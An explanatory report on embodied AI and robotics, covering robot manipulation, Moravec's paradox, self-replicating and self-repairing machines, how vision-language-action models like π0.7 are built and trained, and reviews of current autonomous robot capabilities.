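# Embodied AI and self-assembling systems: how intelligence could act on the physical world at planetary scale

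## What does AI need in order to act on the physical world?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine body, such as an arm, a vehicle or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Most AI systems in use have no such body. They take in and produce text, images or sound, and people do the physical work they depend on, such as building data centres, laying power lines and replacing parts that fail. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Hans Moravec (2000), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected that even if computers soon automated most work with information, a larger number of essential physical tasks would stay with people, including construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

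### Sensing, deciding and acting

When a robot arm picks up a cup of coffee, software uses a camera image to estimate where the cup is, which way the handle points and what is in the way. The software then chooses a grip and a path, and sends commands to the actuators, the parts that turn energy into controlled movement (in most robots, electric motors with gearing). As the arm moves, the hand hides part of the cup, and a finger may nudge it slightly. So the robot senses again, corrects its plan and moves again, many times a second, until it is holding the cup steadily in the air. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next decision.

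Robots differ in who or what decides how they respond to their surroundings. A scripted robot follows a fixed program of motions. Sensors in its joints keep it on its path, but if someone took away the cup it was meant to grasp, it would still close its fingers and continue the program. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm from the manufacturer FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A teleoperated robot is controlled by a person who watches from a distance and makes the decisions. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person in control or a fixed script.

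Most installed industrial robots are still scripted. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million in operation in 2025. Rivière and Denain exclude the large majority of deployed industrial robots from their review because those machines follow scripted or teleoperated routines. The standard definition the federation uses, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", does not require a robot to perceive its surroundings.

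In practice, autonomy and human control often overlap. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan picks items on its own and requests human help with those it cannot handle. Viewers often cannot tell from a video whether someone off camera is steering a robot. Teleoperation is also used to train autonomous robots. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings.

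Testing a robot under human control helps separate the limits of its body from the limits of its control system. *Doing More with Less* (2026) describes a robotic hand with slender fingers and a reduced number of actuators. With human operators making the decisions, a pair of these hands picked up scissors and worked the fingers into the handles in midair, rearranged four bricks, tied rope and turned a glass around without putting it down. The hand's developers chose these demonstrations, so the results don't show how often such tasks succeed. Still, if a fairly simple hand can do this much under human direction, a good part of what autonomous robots lack must be better control rather than better hardware.

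### Why handling things is harder than moving about

Autonomous robots already carry food through city streets and inspect pipes on the seabed, but most manipulation tasks (grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects) remain in the laboratory. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to the fact that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without consequence, but the same error when reaching for a glass would make it miss the glass or break it. Navigation also mostly involves avoiding contact, whereas manipulation requires it, and contact turns small position errors into large forces.

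Suppose a robot arm holds its position stiffly, resisting with 10 newtons of force for every millimetre it is displaced. If the table is one millimetre higher than the software's estimate, the hand presses down on it with 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. If the table is a centimetre higher than estimated, the force is 100 newtons, and something slips, bends or breaks.

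The robot must also grip the cup hard enough to hold it without crushing it. Two fingers that squeeze the cup from opposite sides, each with force *N*, can hold it up by friction only if 2*μN* is at least equal to its weight, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. A 300-gram cup weighs about 3 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 3 newtons if the surface is dry and *μ* = 0.5, and with more than 7 if it is wet and *μ* = 0.2. A ceramic mug can easily withstand that, but a paper cup may buckle. The range of safe forces changes with how wet and how full the cup is, and a camera doesn't show either reliably.

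*A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (Suomalainen, Karayiannidis and Kyrki, 2021) describes two broad ways to control the force between a robot and the objects it touches. The robot can control the force explicitly, for instance by measuring and regulating it, or implicitly, for instance through a springy wrist that yields when it meets resistance. The classic test is fitting a peg into a hole. Robots can also use contact to their advantage. A robot without an exact measurement of a table's height, for example, can lower a finger until it touches the surface. The survey treats such uses of the environment as a research topic in their own right.

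Rigid objects such as pegs are easier for robots to handle than flexible ones. A wooden block can rest on one of six sides, but a towel can bunch up in countless ways, and a cable twists and sags while the robot is trying to plug it in. A robot must also do more than hold an object. The introductory survey *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping* (2016) distinguishes grasping, which restrains an object, from manipulation, which does something with it. To open a lock, for example, a robot must grasp the key and then turn it. The field has no agreed definition of dexterity, but here it means the precision, force control and adaptability with which a robot manipulates an object it has grasped.

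Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that much of the difficulty robots have in acting on the physical world comes from poor hands. Rodney Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has both experience and a stake in the question. He traces the difficulty back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT got a computer-controlled arm to stack blocks. The most common robot hand is still a mid-1960s design with two parallel fingers that open and close. Jointed fingers have never been strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and people who operate robots remotely to record training data feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess, made from watching videos, that the resulting systems are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough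 for folding towels.

Holson later found that he had been too pessimistic. He had drawn up a set of household challenges for humanoids, and in an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* he said that the company Physical Intelligence had completed several of them, including putting a key in a lock, using cameras and no force sensing. More video demonstrations had been enough. This is evidence against the view that robots need a sense of touch to do precise work. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's broader doubt, since Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at around 52 per cent and found no demonstration that the robot could open locks other than those it was shown opening.

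### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He gave an evolutionary explanation for this contrast, which is known as Moravec's paradox. Animals have been refining sight and movement for something like a billion years, so people do these things without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because humans are new to it.

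Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a milder version of the paradox, in which how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave out both kinds because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines until deep learning transformed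 it around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from before Moravec's book.

Narayanan is right that the paradox is no basis for a forecast. Even if robotics is hard because evolution took a long time over it, we can't infer whether it will still be hard in five years. The paradox is more accurate as a description of present systems, whose skill with language does not automatically carry over to controlling a robot. The AI company Anthropic has tested how well general-purpose models handle a robot arm. They do far worse when they command the arm directly than when they work through a vision-language-action model, a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Putting a general model in charge of such a network still gives worse results than using the network alone, but the gap has narrowed. Earlier models lost most of the network's usefulness, while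 the best current ones preserve most of it, and the strongest add something on tasks the network cannot do by itself.

### Four abilities

Even if the control problem were solved and a robot could handle anything a skilled worker can, people would still have to build, repair and supply the robots. A NASA summer study encountered this problem in 1980 when it considered an automated factory on the Moon, where human labour would be very expensive. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's report, observed that any such factory would eventually use up its local minerals, fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and that construction workers would then have to return. This dependence on workers is easy to overlook on Earth because they are close at hand.

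AI would need four abilities to do its own physical work. The first is skilled control, discussed so far. The second is producing new machines, which includes making motors, bearings, sensors and chips as well as assembling them. The third is repairing existing machines and the buildings, cables and pipes they rely on. The fourth is supplying energy and materials, from the mine and the power station to the factory gate. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the first theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s and 1950s, similarly held that such a machine must be able to manipulate information, energy and materials of the kind it is made of. The share of its own needs that a system can meet in this way is called its closure, and human labour has to meet the rest.

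Control matters for the other three, but people disagree about how much. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already divided their work between narrow machines and human judgement, leaving few jobs that better robot hands would automate. But they note that more general robots could bring automation to firms too small to pay for a custom production line. The first view is strongest for mass production, where every part arrives in the same place. It is much weaker for repair and construction, where problems such as a seized bearing or a flooded cable duct are rarely the same twice, so nobody can script the work in advance.

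A self-replicating factory could produce machines before it was autonomous, while people still made every decision. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle consider a factory that at first gets all its control signals from outside and takes over control only as it matures. They also stress that a machine that could only copy itself would be of little use.

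### Self-assembly, self-replication and self-repair

Three terms come up constantly in this subject and are easy to mix up.

In self-assembly, parts form an ordered structure without an outside builder placing each one. Soap molecules do this in water. One end of each molecule attracts water and the other repels it, and these forces alone gather the molecules into small spheres with the water-repelling ends inside. The spheres contain no plan and do not produce more soap.

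A machine, or a set of machines, self-replicates when it builds a working copy of itself. Von Neumann imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape of instructions, adrift in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, checks each against the tape, throws back those it doesn't need, and joins the rest together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies its tape into the duplicate and switches the duplicate on. This is not self-assembly, because the parent machine puts every part in place.

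How impressive a case of replication is depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team in Freitas and Gilbreath considered a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot, which meets the definition but achieves almost nothing. Von Neumann's machine is also supplied with ready-made parts, so his design leaves out who makes them.

A self-repairing system restores its own function after wear or damage, either directly or with its own machines, and without human labour. Some experimental concretes contain dormant bacteria. When water seeps into a crack, the bacteria become active and deposit limestone until the crack closes. Rivière and Denain report that software from the company SkildAI lets a robot keep going with a jammed motor or a missing limb. This is useful, but it falls short of self-repair because the damage remains.

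An automated factory that cannot repair its robots could scrap the broken ones and build replacements, provided that it builds them faster than they fail and can find the materials. The lunar study leaned toward this approach, with new factories taking over from worn-out ones. Even perfect self-repair, however, would not let a system grow if it could not reproduce. According to the book chapter *The Next Evolution*, writers of fiction and speculation about interstellar travel have treated both abilities as essential to a machine that must survive the journey and multiply.

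### Planetary scale

"Planetary scale" means that AI's machines do at least as much physical work as the human workforce. Different robot designs could share that work, but it would take more than a robot in every street.

More than three billion people work worldwide, while 5 million industrial robots are in operation. That is fewer than one robot for every 600 workers, and most of those robots do one job in one place. These counts are only a rough guide to how much work robots can do, because robots and people work different hours and at different speeds. Rivière and Denain find that autonomous robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but could run for 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, or 3.5 times a 40-hour human week. A robot three times slower than a person would therefore do slightly more work in a week than one person, and a robot ten times slower would do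 about a third as much. At those rates, matching the manual labour of a billion people would take between 0.9 and 2.9 billion robots, assuming that the robots never fail and that nobody has to reset them.

Specialised machines can do some jobs far faster than humanoids. One driverless haul truck in a mine moves more rock than a crowd of humanoids with shovels could, and mining companies already run such trucks with little human oversight. The chief executive of the robot maker Figure, whom Brooks quotes, sees a choice between millions of different kinds of robot and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. Either approach, or a mixture of the two, could reach planetary scale in the sense used here.

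## How does a learned model control a robot's body?

With a vision-language-action model (VLA), one network can make a robot fold a shirt or close a drawer on request, without anyone programming each motion. A well-documented example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, describe the model's design, training and results in *π0.7*. The company ran all the tests itself.

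### From camera images to movement

Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google had already trained to connect images with text. That training helps a robot respond to the word "peeler" even if few robot recordings show one. This version of Gemma 3 has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company added a network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, to produce the movements.

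Suppose a person asks a robot to peel a cucumber. The robot and the model repeat this cycle:

1. The robot sends images from up to four cameras: one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one behind. Up to six frames from each camera, taken a second apart, serve as a short-term memory. The robot also sends the positions of its joints.
2. The vision-language model turns the images, joint positions and instruction into a large set of numbers that encodes the scene and the task.
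3. The action expert uses those numbers to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 successive targets for the robot's joints. Most of the company's robots go through 50 targets a second, so a chunk covers one second.
4. A simple controller on the robot drives the motors towards each target in turn.
5. After 15 or 25 targets, the robot drops the rest of the chunk and switches to a new one, computed from newer images.

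The plan therefore changes two or three times a second. Between changes, the controller keeps correcting the joints, but if the cucumber rolls away, the hand keeps moving towards the cucumber's old position until the next chunk arrives. The model gets no readings from touch or force sensors, so it can detect that the peeler is pressing too hard only from the images and joint positions.

Working in chunks gives the model time to compute. On a data-centre chip, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk in its simplest configuration and 127 in its slowest, while the robot needs a new target every 20. The model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, because a robot that waited for each target would move in jerks. The company simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that successive chunks would join smoothly.

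For longer jobs, another network of the same design breaks the task into steps such as "pick up the peeler" and passes them to π0.7 one at a time. A person can also give these steps.

### Turning noise into a movement

A robot usually has more than one good way to move. Suppose a bottle stands between its hand and a cup. In half of the training recordings, the hand passed to the left of the bottle, and in the other half it passed to the right. A network trained to predict a single movement with the smallest average squared error would output the average of the two routes, and the hand would knock the bottle over.

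Flow matching, the method π0.7 uses, avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into one complete movement. Let *a* be a recorded action chunk, written as a list of numbers, and let *ε* be a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes them in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1:

*x* = (1 − *s*) *ε* + *s a*

When *s* is 0, *x* is pure noise, and when *s* is 1, it is the recorded movement. The network *v* receives the mixture *x*, the proportion *s*, and the images, joint positions and instruction, which together make up *o*. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, which is *a* − *ε*. Training adjusts the network to make its squared error as small as possible on average:

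‖ *v*(*x*, *s*, *o*) − (*a* − *ε*) ‖²

To produce a new movement, the computer sets *x* to fresh noise and moves it in small steps along the predicted direction *v*. π0.7 takes five steps, so in the basic version each one replaces *x* with *x* + *v*/5. The first step moves *x* toward a compromise between left and right. But as *x* takes shape, it starts to resemble one route more than the other, and the later steps complete that route. Different noise can lead to different routes, but with a well-trained network the movement follows one of them rather than a path halfway between.

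Other robot models use diffusion, a closely related method that also produces movements by removing noise step by step. In diffusion, the network usually learns to predict the noise in the mixture instead of the direction.

### What a robot can learn from

Recordings of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, are the most direct training material because they pair each image with the exact command that followed. The network is trained to maximize the probability of the recorded commands, given the camera images and joint readings at the time. But an hour of data takes a person an hour to produce, and the network copies the person's hesitations and mistakes along with the skill. A small error can also put the robot in a situation that never came up in the recordings, where it has nothing to imitate.

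Developers deal with this by repetition. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual loop: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and hopes it will eventually build itself. After four days of this loop, Axol could do one fairly simple step in its own production, smoothing the edges of spacers used in its assembly.

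In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Physical Intelligence's version, Recap, came out in November 2025 with a vision-language-action model called π\*0.6. Recap combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who take over when an attempt goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from success at each moment. Actions that turn out better than the estimate are labeled good, and the others are labeled bad. The vision-language-action model trains on both kinds of action with their labels. When it controls the robot, it receives the "good" label as an input so that it produces actions like those labeled good in training.

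Practice of this kind can make a robot faster and more reliable than imitation alone. But it ties up real robots, and a person or an automated system must reset the scene and judge each attempt. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that needs only a few hours of data to improve speed on precise tasks.

**Simulation.** A simulated robot can attempt a task millions of times without breaking anything. This works well for walking, where the main contact is between feet and ground, but less well for towels, cables and tight fits, where small errors in simulated friction or stiffness can change the outcome. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say that simulated data alone is not enough. They have a commercial interest in this view because their company has built its business on real-world data.

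**Human video.** Videos of people cooking or repairing things show far more objects and places than robot recordings do. But they don't contain motor commands, and a five-fingered hand moves differently from a two-fingered gripper, so a robot can more easily learn from them what should happen to an object than how to make it happen.

**World models.** A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often by generating images or video. Developers can train it on ordinary video and use its predictions to guide a robot. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the controller itself on a video generator. The resulting "world-action model" predicts future frames and robot movements together. Unlike a VLA, which starts from training on what things look like and what people call them, this model starts from training on how things move.

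Wang and colleagues compared many versions of the design and found that the two kinds of prediction helped each other most when the action network was large enough and could draw directly on the predicted video. Human video let the model handle a wider range of scenes, while robot recordings taught it commands the robot could carry out. Training on both at once worked best. The benefit appeared mainly in scenes unlike those the robot had trained on.

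### Using bad recordings as well as good ones

Most developers of robot models filter out clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts, since a network trained on everything tends to blend good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues kept these recordings and labelled them with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in each segment. A slow attempt in which the robot drops a cucumber might be labelled with a length of 8,000 time steps (160 seconds), a quality of 2, and a mistake at the moment of the drop.

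When the robot is working, its instructions always specify quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than about 85 per cent of the recordings. The model can exaggerate the effect of these labels by predicting a movement with and without them, then going further in the direction of the difference.

This lets π0.7 learn from the attempts of older models, including the specialists that the company trained with Recap. The one general model did about as well as each task's specialist at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It completed more per hour than the specialists on boxes and the harder laundry. A version trained without the labels and another without the older models' attempts both did worse.

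π0.7 can also take a picture as part of its instruction. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, but an image of the gripper on the handle does. A separate world model with 14 billion parameters generates such subgoal images from the current scene, and refreshes them every four seconds or when the step changes. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips, so the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

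The subgoal images helped most when an instruction went against the pattern in the training recordings. In those recordings, robots always moved food from the fridge to the microwave. When the company asked for the reverse, the images were critical to success.

### The air fryer

The company's best-known test was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no robot demonstrations. Given only the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper. It did much better when a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company's earlier models did very badly even with coaching, because they did not follow the individual commands well enough.

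The researchers then used the coaching commands to train the network that chooses the steps. After this training, the robot did roughly as well without a coach as it had with one, although nobody had steered its arms through the task. Talking a robot through a job takes less equipment and skill than operating it by remote control, so this method could lower the cost of teaching robots.

Ai and colleagues scored this test by progress, giving one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, which is more lenient than counting only complete successes. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reported that guidance raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent, but that figure does not come from the paper.

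Sources also disagree about how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It called these "quite different" from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* pointed out that in the DROID material a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato.

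Ai and colleagues concede that the dataset is so large that they can't say for certain which tasks are new. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the user benefits whether or not a task is new. That is reasonable for kitchens, where most tasks resemble something in the data, but less reassuring for work such as repairing a rare machine, where there may be no close match to recombine.

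### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

The shirt-folding test is stronger evidence of transfer, meaning success with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies outside the training data. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry mainly with a pair of small, light robot arms. It then tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e pair but no laundry folding.

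The UR5e arms stand at the sides of the table and approach the cloth from a different angle than the small robot does, so repeating the recorded motions would have worked poorly. People usually tilted the small robot's gripper to pin the fabric against the table. The model gripped from straight above when it controlled the UR5e pair, which suits the larger arms better.

For comparison, the company chose ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

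| | Average progress through the task | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The success rates are almost identical, but the test was small. If the operators' true rate were 80 per cent, anything from 20 to 28 successes in 30 attempts would be unsurprising, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the operators and the model. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 per cent, so one of the published figures seems slightly off. A fold counted if its edge landed within 5 inches (13 centimetres) of the right place, but a complete success also required full marks for the finished shirt.

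The operators were also new to these arms and would probably have improved after an afternoon of practice. The result shows that a skill recorded on one body can carry over to a very different one, at about the level of an expert's first tries. It does not show that robots fold as well as people, who can fold shirts almost perfectly by hand. If other skills carry over too, companies could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the results on heavy industrial ones, without starting again for each new robot design.

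Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

### How much data there is, and whether more helps

Far less data exists for training robots than for training language models. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), most of them text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 200 million hours to read that much. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model on roughly 6,400 hours of human video and robot recordings combined, about 30,000 times less. In November 2025, the company Generalist announced a collection of 270,000 hours of physical manipulation, which is still about 700 times less than the 200 million hours of reading.

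Hours are a crude measure. An hour of video from several cameras contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, but much of it is repetitive because one frame looks much like the next. Robot models also start with what their vision-language or video models have learned.

There is good evidence that more data helps under some conditions. Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. With labels, performance kept rising as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse, but without them, extra data could make the model worse.

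The variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity. In a second experiment, the researchers trained one model without the fifth of their robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both models trained on the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new tasks.

Neither experiment gives a curve for forecasting how many hours a robot would need to reach, say, 99 per cent success on unfamiliar work. Generalist said that its model's prediction error fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of the data, much as it does in language models. But a model can predict a demonstrator's next movement more accurately and still fail to finish the job, for example because the robot drops the part.

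If data is the main obstacle, robots at work could help to remove it. A thousand robots running 20 hours a day would record 270,000 hours in two weeks, and 100,000 robots would reach 200 million hours in about 100 days. But the experiment on variety suggests that recordings of 100,000 robots packing the same box would teach a model little about anything else. Yet companies are likely to put robots into repetitive jobs first.

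### Models since π0.7

Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other companies through an online service in October 2026, without naming them. Most early users' robots received their movement commands from computers in the cloud, and some had network connection problems.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a VLA that controls a humanoid's legs and trunk as well as its arms and hands (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and sends the VLA its next instruction. In November, the company released a successor, which it described as its most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

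In DeepMind's own tests of the July model, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, success rates varied widely with the task and the hand. Arms with simple grippers succeeded in 89.6 per cent of precise insertions and 74.2 per cent of general pick-and-place attempts. The humanoid Apollo, fitted with five-fingered hands, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, which is harder because the threads have to line up first. Apollo closed a zip-lock bag in 40 per cent of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32 per cent. DeepMind also acknowledged that the robots need to move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026).

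The planning model often misjudges how much of a task a robot has completed. Choosing among five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time. It was much better at recognising when an action should end, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. Reinforcement learning depends on such judgements, so a robot whose software misjudges its progress still needs a person to score its practice.

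## What can robots do without human control today?

Demonstrations like the air fryer and the folded shirts show what one model can do on tasks its makers picked. For a wider view, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in February 2026. Five were from industry, six were from the home and three mainly involved moving about. They chose tasks that matter economically, that draw on skills useful elsewhere, and that enough robots had attempted to allow a judgement. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They relied on papers, company claims, videos and interviews with roboticists, and ran no tests of their own.

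They then placed each task at one of five levels:

| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
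| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work that meets safety and quality standards | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

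### From flat-pack furniture to the seabed

To complete the furniture task, a robot would have to assemble something like an IKEA dressing table without having trained on that model, and take at most four times as long as an average person. In the closest attempt Rivière and Denain found, a robot at Berkeley holds planks in place while a person drives in the screws. The robot handles only one kind of plank, and the last plank has special handles for it to grip.

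The cooking task requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to make new recipes of the same kinds after fewer than ten demonstrations. The robot Zippy cooks meat on a griddle for professional chefs at about 60 per cent of human speed, but people peel and chop the ingredients first. The rating is low partly because of how the reviewers defined the task. They acknowledge that robots have demonstrated more parts of the cooking task than of furniture assembly, but nobody had tried to teach a robot new recipes from a few examples.

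Nobody had attempted the full cable task of connecting three kinds of cable inside a PC case so that the computer starts. Outside a case, a research robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99 per cent reliability at human speed. Inside a case, however, the arm has little room and the socket is mostly hidden from the cameras.

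Robots have also put earphones into a charging case, inserted keys into locks and laced shoes, usually three to five times slower than a person. Google DeepMind's robot needed 2,000 demonstrations to lace a shoe in 70 per cent of attempts at an easy version of the task. On a messier version, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts after 3,000 demonstrations.

Robots were further along with laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans. A robot from the company Dyna folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4 per cent success and no human help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60 per cent of a person's. But the robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so their estimate would mean a person takes about a minute. Few people need that long, so the two figures probably don't describe the same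 thing.

Tidying a bedroom got the same rating as laundry, mainly because of π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. After the model was trained on data from about 104 homes, a robot running it could make beds and put clothes in baskets in homes outside the training data, though it often needed more than one try.

At the top of the scale, a small robot submarine called Hydrus films pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres and runs for two hours on a charge. It has no published reliability figures, but Rivière and Denain infer from several years of commercial use that it works more than 99 per cent of the time. Hydrus does not have to touch anything. Warehouse picking, the only manipulation task with the same rating, takes place in a space that engineers can arrange around the robot.

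### Speed is a smaller problem than transfer

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but their speeds varied widely. Figure's humanoid was about 40 per cent slower than a person at loading a dishwasher, while a robot folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle. They think speed matters less because a robot can work long hours and few household chores are urgent.

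The "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges that Benjie Holson drew up, show why. The challenges are graded bronze, silver and gold in five categories. Holson expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company's own account, reports that its robots won gold in three categories, with tasks such as washing a greasy pan and going through a door that closes by itself. In the other two, the gold-medal task was physically impossible for the robot. For example, its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

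The robots' average success rate was only 52 per cent, though on average they got 72 per cent of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence says it could have done more to raise the success rate, and most tasks took less than nine hours of new recordings. In the company's comparison, a vision-language model given the same recordings but no earlier training on robots never finished a task and averaged 9 per cent progress.

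Broad robot training makes it much quicker to teach a new skill, but the skill may not carry over to other objects. In demonstrations with a key, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to Rivière and Denain that it had learned those particular locks. General-purpose robots are worth having because they can handle new objects. A robot that can open only one lock has little commercial value, because a purpose-built device would do the job more cheaply and reliably.

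Some employers, such as warehouses, can avoid the problem by keeping everything around the robot the same, but a family or a building contractor can't. Transfer can also be partial. Physical Intelligence had shown robots working in unfamiliar homes, but nobody had tested how they cope with a nearly full dishwasher or with food that has dried onto the plates. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can transfer a skill unless its developers have explicitly shown that it can.

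One possible cause is that many VLAs make little use of their instructions. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the internal representations of 12 VLAs matched the geometry of robot movements. A closer match went with higher success in a simulated test for the part of the representation that came from images, but the link was weak for the part that came from text. The researchers conclude that, after training on a particular set of tasks, these models move mainly according to what the cameras show. Such a robot will tend to do the usual thing in a familiar scene, whatever the user asks for. Correlations across 12 models can't prove this conclusion, but it fits the test in which π0.7 needed subgoal images to move food from the microwave to the fridge instead of the other way round.

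### An independent test on real robots

Most of the figures so far come from companies testing their own robots. Outsiders test less because it is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testers need a robot and someone to put the objects back after every attempt. The article also describes a problem at RoboArena, a project in which volunteers compare pairs of models on real robots. Some teams often did not finish the evaluations they had accepted, which could distort the ranking.

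*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to be affordable for any laboratory. The kit costs about $1,050 and consists of a $200 robot arm, two cameras, household objects and a photographer's light box that keeps the lighting constant. Before each attempt, the tester lays a reference photograph over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match, so that every model starts from the same arrangement.

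In one study, researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, such as stacking blocks, folding a towel and opening a toy oven. They trained seven models on all 500 recordings, then gave each model 50 attempts in familiar conditions and 40 with something changed, such as the colour of the towel or the number of times to press a button. π0.5 scored highest, with 54 per cent in familiar conditions and 35 per cent in changed ones. Three models with no earlier robot training scored between 12 and 18 per cent in familiar conditions.

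Grouping π0.5's results by type of task shows where it had trouble:

| Tasks | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, placing and folding (5 tasks) | 17 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Repeating an action a set number of times (3 tasks) | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Opening the oven and wiping a whiteboard (2 tasks) | 5 of 10 | No attempts |

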